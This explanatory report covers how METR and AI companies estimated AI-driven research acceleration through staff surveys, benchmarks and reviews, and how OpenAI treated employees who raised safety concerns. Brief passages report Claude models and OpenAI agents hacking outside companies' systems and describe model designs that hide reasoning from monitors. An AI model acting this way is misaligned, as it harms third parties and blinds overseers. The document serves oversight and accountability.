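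METR doubted five of the seven claims and left the other two open. Only two of the seven claims could be compared with publicly visible work, and METR's researchers relied on their own impressions of what valuable work looks like.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that these staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, but they may instead have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. If knowing about past mistakes makes people more accurate, a company could improve its surveys by telling staff about the trial first, though doing so would also reveal which way it expects the answers to go.

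The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. Looking back, respondents put the value of AI in March 2025 at 1.3 times. That is close to what the developers in the first trial believed at the time, when the measurements showed that AI slowed them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so they could be remembering correctly, but the survey couldn't check this.

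Records of the work avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and METR compared this with the time staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. Several of the staff also estimated their own savings, and every estimate was lower than the model's.

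The researcher treats the model's figures as a loose upper limit. In a check of eight code changes by one staff member, about three and a half were work the person would not have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without it. The researcher also compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates of how long tasks would have taken. This was a reasonable check of whether the model's estimates matched people's, but people's estimates of work without AI were what had been wrong in 2025.

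METR recommends that AI companies ask their staff about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work. Managers can compare many employees, but their own hopes for AI may bias them. In Atlassian's survey, 64% of leaders associated greater use of AI with better outcomes.

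## Staff surveys as evidence for Anthropic's safety decisions

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of the company's junior researchers. A model with that ability might help build its successors so quickly that safety work fell behind, which is why Anthropic's rules put such a model at a stricter safety level, called ASL-4.

Anthropic would normally have relied on automatic tests, in which the model attempts research and engineering tasks that a program marks. By then most of these tests were saturated, meaning the model scored close to the maximum. They could show that Opus 4.6 was good at the tasks, but not whether it was ready for a research job. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

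### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months. Respondents had to assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

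Five of the 16 gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "none of the participants" thought the model met the threshold.

Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It said this person "was clearly answering something different", and its summary treated the missing answer as a no.

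| | Chance below 50% | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's summary | 16 | 0 | 0 |

METR called this a significant issue. It proposed reporting that one participant had not answered directly and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR published two reviews, one of the report as Anthropic first issued it and one that assumed Anthropic would make this correction, as it had agreed to do.

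Anthropic used the 16 survey answers to support its argument that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher, and therefore could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the model could not automate those either and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing AI's progress in different sciences. It also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing anyone. If researchers spent 80% of their time writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and AI did all of that almost instantly, people would still have to do the remaining 20%, but research could go up to five times as fast. Staff could then truthfully say that the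 model could not replace a colleague, even though the danger the question was meant to detect had already arrived.

### What was wrong with the questions

METR's most serious criticism of the questionnaire was that its lowest option, "below 50%", was too broad. All 16 employees would tick it if they thought the chance was 1%, and also if they thought it was 45%. An estimate of 1% would support the claim that the risk is very low, but 45% would contradict it. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. People are poor at telling a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the extra precision would be partly false, but even a rough figure would separate 1% from 45%.

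The survey's wording also pointed towards one answer. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened it by saying it was one of the main inputs on ruling ASL-4 out or in. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was acceptable to mention the survey's purpose, but plausible that the framing led people to understate the model's capabilities. It classed this as a minor issue.

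Employees who know what their answers are for can distort them, answering "unlikely" if they want the release to go ahead or "likely" if they want stricter safeguards. The phrase about what "we don't expect to see" is harder to defend, because respondents read their employer's view just before giving their own. METR recommended neutral wording.

METR also criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied more risk. This kind of follow-up corrects real mistakes, but it can only lower the number of yeses. Suppose that, on careful thought, three of the 16 employees believe that the model meets the threshold. One of them misreads the question and says no, and two of the other 13 misread it and say yes, so the first count is four yeses. The company contacts those four, and the two who misread the question change their answers. Nobody contacts the person who wrongly said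 no, so the company reports two yeses instead of three. In the actual survey, Anthropic could have avoided this bias by also contacting the other 11 employees.

A private conversation with the company can also pressure an employee in a way that a form does not. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but they gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure, and it rated this issue minor too.

METR also called the small sample a minor issue. If one in ten of the company's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. More respondents would reduce that error but would not help if most staff shared the same mistaken idea of the model.

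METR had reason to suspect a shared mistake, because the experienced programmers in its own trial had believed that AI saved them time when it slowed them down. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools. Survey respondents had to make this kind of judgement about a new model combined with software that nobody had yet built. METR asked Anthropic to state in future what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

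### What METR accepted

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own measurements of the length of programming tasks the model could complete. It also noted that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found these helpful but not sufficient.

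METR said that if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The survey mattered most when Anthropic released the model, because there had not yet been months of public use to check it against. A correct conclusion in this case is weak evidence that the next survey will lead to one.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR began the review on March 6, 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered both versions on April 27. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and METR could say if anything had been redacted, but Anthropic made no redactions.

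Anthropic could also veto publication. If a company blocks only harsh reviews, readers see a favourable selection, much as METR's later trial lost the tasks on which AI helped most. The agreement reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

Even an unused veto can also affect a review, because reviewers may soften criticism to get it published. The corrected version still listed four significant issues and three minor ones, so any softening was limited. METR called the process a pilot and said it aimed to move towards agreements that allow only redactions.

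### Mythos Preview and the fourfold gain

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One said it could replace an entry-level researcher, and this time Anthropic did not follow up.

The two results are hard to compare. For Opus 4.6, five people gave contrary answers, but none did after Anthropic messaged them directly. If Anthropic had contacted the one person who said yes about Mythos Preview, that answer might have changed too. Leaving answers alone avoids correcting only one side, but it keeps any misunderstandings. Anthropic could have published both the first answers and the revised ones.

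In a separate poll, Anthropic asked staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them. The geometric mean of their answers was close to four times. A geometric mean limits the influence of very large answers. If four people answer 1.5, 2, 4 and 20, the ordinary average is 6.9 and the geometric mean is 3.9. A post by the LessWrong user wunan discusses an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users of its models, in which the median answer was two times and the ordinary average was more than three.

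Averaging cannot remove an error that most respondents share. In METR's first trial, developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they worked at only 0.84 times their normal speed, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to different people using much better tools.

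Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, raised the more basic objection that Anthropic had not clearly defined "productivity uplift". Some staff may therefore have answered about speed and others about value. The two can differ widely, as they did for the academic's website, so an average of such mixed answers would measure neither.

Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to say so if the answers mostly reflected a general impression that would not change with the wording of the question. It preferred that a third party interview employees, managers and leaders, asking the same questions at every AI company. It was most interested in the views of staff who demonstrably understood the different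 definitions of uplift and had thought about forecasting AI. These staff would give clearer answers, but choosing them introduces a selection effect, because people who spend time forecasting AI may expect more from it than their colleagues do.

### What four times would mean for AI progress

According to the full title of Redwood Research's post, a true fourfold gain would radically shorten its author's expected wait for much more powerful AI. A simple calculation shows how such a gain could affect progress, and how much the result depends on assumptions that a staff survey cannot supply.

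AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose that each accounted for half of past progress. Researchers need both their own work and computing power for experiments, so making staff four times as productive does not produce new methods four times as fast. If u is the gain in staff productivity and a is the weight of staff work in finding new methods, then

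speed of overall progress = (1 + u^a) / 2

where 1 is the contribution from computing power, which continues at its old rate. When a is 0.5, staff work and experiments matter equally. A fourfold gain then doubles the pace of new methods, and overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast.

| Weight of staff work (a) | Overall progress if staff are 4 times as productive | Overall progress if staff are 12 times as productive |
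|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
| 0.7 | 1.8 times as fast | 3.3 times as fast |

At 1.5 times the old speed, three years of progress would take two, and the better models that result could raise productivity again. But if a reported fourfold gain corresponded to only a 5% gain in value, overall progress would speed up by about 1%. The definition of the question therefore matters more here than the difference between the rows.

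Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the productivity gain from AI without surveying staff. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He noted that others at METR disagreed, and that the mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by another person.

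METR's earlier example of an engineer who writes documents and code gives a rough version of the calculation. If a day's value is the square root of (documents × code), writing eight times the code with the same documents multiplies that value by √8, or about 2.8. The gain falls to 2 times if AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job. If code instead counts for only a quarter of a researcher's output, the gain is 1.7 times. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. Counting code avoids the errors people make when judging their own work, but the result depends on assumptions about what code is worth.

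### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, covered February to July. It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) put it, because the company's best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

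The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

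The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. If the estimate could easily be wrong by 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure is above two would be about 46%, or lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. Either way, "not yet" is a negative answer to a question that was still open, as "none of the participants" had been six months earlier.

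In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

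The estimate rose in later system cards, the documents in which Anthropic describes each model's abilities and safety tests. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the speedup was 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model. Adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the figure to about 1.9. People who could see only the released models could plausibly have argued that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

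### Asking researchers what they would give up

In November 2026, OpenAI tried a different kind of question, asking researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would trade for their coding agents. Researchers can answer this without knowing what "productive" means, because computing power and headcount are amounts that a manager can measure and price.

The answers can also be set against claims about productivity. Suppose again that research output depends equally on staff work and computing power, so that it behaves like √(staff work × computing power). A researcher whom agents make u times as productive would be no worse off keeping the agents and giving up a share s of the computing power if

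u × (1 − s) = 1

A researcher who would give up half of it is therefore treating the agents as a twofold gain. Someone who claims a fourfold gain should be willing to give up three-quarters, and someone who claims a twelvefold gain should be willing to give up 92%. A person who finds that trade absurd has probably exaggerated the gain or counted extra work of little value.

The same answer gives a different figure under other assumptions. If experiments count for two-thirds of output and staff work for one-third, a researcher who would give up half the computing power is treating the agents as a fourfold gain. The trade researchers would accept is more informative than any multiple calculated from it, as long as the company publishes the trade.

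Comparing agents with extra headcount is harder, because a new colleague may take months to become useful and needs other people's time, while an agent is available at once. A researcher might prefer agents to two new colleagues over the next month but prefer the colleagues over the next two years, so the survey question has to specify a time period.

Trade-off questions also give staff a new reason to misreport. A researcher who says that agents are worth half the team's computing power may worry that managers will cut the budget in response, so the safe answer is to value the agents less. Respondents give up nothing in a hypothetical trade, too, and people asked what they would donate named much larger sums than people who were giving away real money.

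A company could give the answers real consequences with a rule that economists have used since the 1960s. Each researcher states the least computing power they would accept in exchange for two weeks without agents. The company then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as large as the stated amount, the researcher receives the offered computing power and works without agents, and otherwise nothing changes.

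Suppose a researcher would give up the agents for no less than twice the usual computing power. If the researcher claims to need four times the usual amount and the offer is three times, the researcher misses a good trade. If the researcher claims that 1.5 times is enough and the offer is 1.8 times, the researcher gives up the agents for less than they are worth. Honesty is the best choice because the stated amount affects whether the trade happens but not how much computing power is offered.

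Even under this rule, the company would learn only what researchers believe agents are worth. Most developers in METR's first trial kept using an AI tool that had slowed them down, and they might have given up computing power for it too. Some researchers would probably refuse to take part, as developers did in METR's later trial because they did not want to work without AI. The company could still learn something from the refusals. No AI company is publicly known to have run such an exchange.

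### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR carried out the kind of outside investigation that Redwood Research had asked for, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent much of the time on records, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, and the amounts staff spent on agents. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR had recommended tracking measures such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on research, and it now saw data on both.

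METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times and read internal surveys of self-reported uplift, broken down by team. The two sides agreed in advance on a wide range of interview topics, excluding especially sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject, met frequently with METR staff, collected data and commented on the analysis.

Unlike a form, an interviewer can ask what a person means by "faster" and then ask for an example. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. A single speedup multiple would have hidden this change in which work people do. Another researcher said that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, which a survey about AI would likely have missed.

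In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People choose whether to vote, and on Slack they can usually see their colleagues' earlier votes, so early high answers may encourage more.

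The change between the polls may be more reliable than either figure. If staff overestimated by a factor of three both times, the true gains would be two and four times, but the second would still be double the first. The comparison holds only if the size of the error stays the same, which it would not if better models led people to take on more low-value work, or if different people answered each poll.

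For the company as a whole, METR relied on other evidence. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Before the investigation, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

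| Evidence | Estimated gain | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Slack polls, October 2026 | staff about 12 times as productive | voluntary, informal and visible to colleagues |
| Benchmark index | progress 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8) | covers mostly tasks with checkable answers |
| METR's overall judgement | progress about 2 times as fast (1.3 to 3) | outsiders cannot see most of the evidence |

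The first row measures something different from the other two, so they need not conflict. In the simple calculation above, a twelvefold gain for staff would speed up overall progress by 1.6 to 3.3 times. A true fourfold gain would also fit the benchmark results if staff work mattered a great deal, so those results cannot show how much the polls overstate the gain.

The benchmark figure is less certain than its range suggests, because the range covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

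METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the increase. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. When knowledgeable people disagree after seeing the same data, averaging their answers would hide that disagreement, which is the most useful thing they reported.

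METR depended on a small number of people for its information, a pipeline it described as relatively narrow, and Anthropic denied a few of its requests. Its view of which bottlenecks might stop progress from speeding up further changed several times as it received more detail. METR therefore had little confidence in its final view that there were none for the next 12 months. A shorter investigation might have ended with one of the earlier views.

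The people it interviewed were also still employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic was about to go public in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Staff who owned shares might have wanted the company to look fast, or feared that a report of dangerous speed would bring restrictions. Interviewing more of them would not remove the resulting bias unless the effects of these motives happened to balance.

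### Conclusions without the evidence

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

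Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The second reason has some merit as an argument against publishing the details, but a regulator could read them in confidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

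Redaction rights are less dangerous than a veto because they cannot remove a conclusion, but they can still make it hard to use. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed about how to put it together. Outsiders therefore have to trust a judgement that other experts might not share if they saw the same evidence.

The terms of METR's work with AI companies have varied.

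| Work in 2026 | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February Risk Report | redact, or veto publication | Anthropic did neither |
| Industry-wide risk report | not approve or block publication | METR published it |
| Assessment of October | redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the industry-wide report in the table, called its terms a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. It also warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, but they give it access to their models and free use of them. Whatever its contracts say about redactions, METR needs the companies' goodwill for its next investigation.

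The October assessment excluded the most sensitive subjects from its interviews. A separate investigation that METR began in September had broader terms. Anthropic had discovered that Claude models, given internet access by mistake, had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. The company engaged METR for an initial eight weeks and gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that employees would have permission to share confidential information with the investigators. That permission removes a confidentiality obstacle that changing a survey's wording cannot, but it came from the employer and covered only one group of investigators and one subject.

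## OpenAI employees who raised concerns outside the company

Anthropic's staff could talk to METR about the cybersecurity incidents because the company had agreed to it. Employees who warn outsiders without their employer's consent risk losing their jobs, and sometimes money they have already earned. The best-documented cases are from OpenAI, though its competitors may treat critics no better.

### A lifelong promise not to criticise

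In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Piper adds that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

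Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left that year, refused to sign. This put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained such a provision, called it embarrassing and said he had not known about it. Days later, Business Insider's *documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024) described evidence that the company had used the threat. OpenAI then told former employees that their equity was safe whether or not they had signed. It also removed the clause from its standard paperwork and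 said it would release people from promises they had already made.

The clause may have done harm even if, as Altman said, OpenAI never took anyone's equity, because people who kept quiet to protect their shares gave the company no reason to take them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers the signers feared were not illegal. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their statement that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

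OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It also cited its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. But the signatories wanted to be able to warn people outside the company, and hotline reports stay inside it.

### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns a few weeks earlier. The product was a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called that "absolutely false".

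No public evidence settles who is right. The timing is only modest evidence of retaliation, because objecting to products is part of a safety executive's job. If an executive makes four serious objections a year, the six weeks after each one add up to 24 weeks, so a dismissal for an unrelated reason would fall in one of those periods 46% of the time. Even if every retaliatory dismissal came that quickly, the timing would only about double the odds of retaliation.

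It would be more informative to know, for example, whether the colleague complained before or after her objections, and how OpenAI treated other people who faced the same accusation. Companies rarely release such records, and often have good privacy reasons not to. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger legal protection, say that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, and that this sends a message to the remaining staff. The staff would get the same message if OpenAI's account were true, since they cannot check it either.

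### Three researchers and an outside safety group

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The dispute began over how to monitor AI models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer and write less down. Balesni and Korbak wanted companies to agree not to build them. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the idea with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he shared a version without company secrets.

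In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed METR to investigate, with Korbak as its main technical contact, and METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the records. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning.

OpenAI investigated the leak. According to the Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

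| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once | They had spoken up about safety or worked with outside groups |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it, and not only in their work with the outside group | They never gave any to people outside the company |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
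| Wang and an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened a message by mistake and reported it |
| Explanation | It found a further breach of trust, which it will not describe | They received nothing in writing |

Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) includes his post and OpenAI's reply, in which the company wrote that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the researchers about keeping models' reasoning readable. METR declined to comment, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR would not be a neutral source, because it depends on OpenAI for access and has since hired Greenblatt,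 who denies leaking anything to The Information.

Critics called the dismissals retaliation. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," said Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, quoted by Common Dreams. Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the news came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. Koch also leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company insiders, and co-wrote the article about Kokotajlo's case, so these criticisms are not independent of one another.

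The researchers' earlier outspokenness counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted to punish opinions had earlier chances to do it. While still at OpenAI, Balesni posted that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, and Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, collects these posts. But OpenAI does not describe its accusation, so the researchers cannot answer it and nobody else can judge it. The deleted messages could have supported either account, so the dispute is harder to resolve without them.

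Twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman on October 29 to ask what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter also says that two employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

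OpenAI later replayed the hack with new monitoring software, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers had the advantage of hindsight because they built the software after the incident, but the result supports the two employees' warning. The employees were willing, informed and free to speak, but their warning did not prevent the hack.

### What confidentiality protects

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Rivals could copy a model's design, attackers could exploit a list of security weaknesses, and customers expect their data to stay private. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids, partly for national security reasons, unless the law protects the disclosure. The need for secrecy doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause, which bans even criticism that reveals no secrets.

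Confidentiality is hardest to reconcile with safety when the confidential information is the source of the danger. If a new design makes a model's reasoning unreadable, an employee cannot fully explain the problem without describing the design, and outsiders cannot check a warning that leaves it out. Anthropic has the same difficulty. It told its staff to share information with METR, but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. METR's evaluators have an office and internal tools at Anthropic, but staff may not tell them about the kind of design that worried Balesni and Korbak.

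An employee can sometimes argue against a whole class of designs without confirming that the company is working on one, as Balesni says he did. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential details. Both approaches work better for general questions than for a specific fault in one model.

Staff also need to know whom they may talk to. OpenAI tells them they may report to outside authorities without notifying the company, but its examples are government bodies, such as regulators and Congress. METR and Redwood Research are non-profits, so staff need OpenAI's permission to talk to them. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such groups. A vague rule can deter people more than a strict one, because cautious employees will avoid even conversations the company would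 have allowed.

### Reporting inside the company

Most employees who see a problem will first report it internally. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its rules for internal reports. A few months earlier, insiders had complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get permission before speaking to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop employees from reporting to regulators.

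The current version, which OpenAI (2026) issued in January, divides reports into misconduct, which means breaking the law or company policy, and AI safety concerns, which are good-faith worries that the technology could cause harm. Staff can report either through the Integrity Line, which lets them exchange messages with the company anonymously.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. The company sets no deadlines for AI safety concerns and does not treat its review of them as a formal investigation. Reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The review therefore offers little to an employee who thinks the right people have made a bad decision, although reviewers can pass the concern on to a committee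 of the board.

The policy also lists unapproved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and OpenAI invites staff to report both. Global Security Investigations, the team that questioned the three researchers, is one of the offices that receive misconduct reports. An employee who had talked to an outside group about a safety problem would have reason to be wary of reporting the problem there.

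In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company and judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The remaining gaps include the lack of an appeal and uncertainty over whether an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, which covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules. Reports go to the officer responsible for those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also has an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. Google told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing. As of January 2026,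 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies, according to AIWI.

A published policy does not show that the channel it describes is safe to use. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the insider had reported internally first, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. These figures describe different groups, so the true ratio between the retaliation rates is unknown. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would face retaliation about six times as often as those who did not (95/75 against 5/25). Part of the gap also exists because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it has never heard about.

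AIWI notes that Anthropic is the first company of its kind to promise reviews of how well its reporting system works, though AIWI's praise doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. Staff would learn more from figures on how many people use the system, and how many do so anonymously, than from the wording of the policy.

### What silence tells outsiders

The more likely a company's employees would be to speak up about a problem, the more their silence suggests to outsiders that nothing is wrong.

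Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that ten employees would know about it. Each of them would speak publicly with probability s, independently of the others, and nobody would raise a false alarm. Then

P(problem, given silence) = 0.2 × (1 − s)¹⁰ / (0.2 × (1 − s)¹⁰ + 0.8)

Among 1,000 such companies, 200 would have a problem. If s is 2%, all ten employees would stay silent at 163 of those 200. These 163 would look exactly like the 800 companies with no problem, so the chance that a company where all ten stay silent has a problem is 163/963, or 17%.

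| Chance that each employee would speak | Chance that all ten stay silent about a real problem | Chance of a problem, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 17% |
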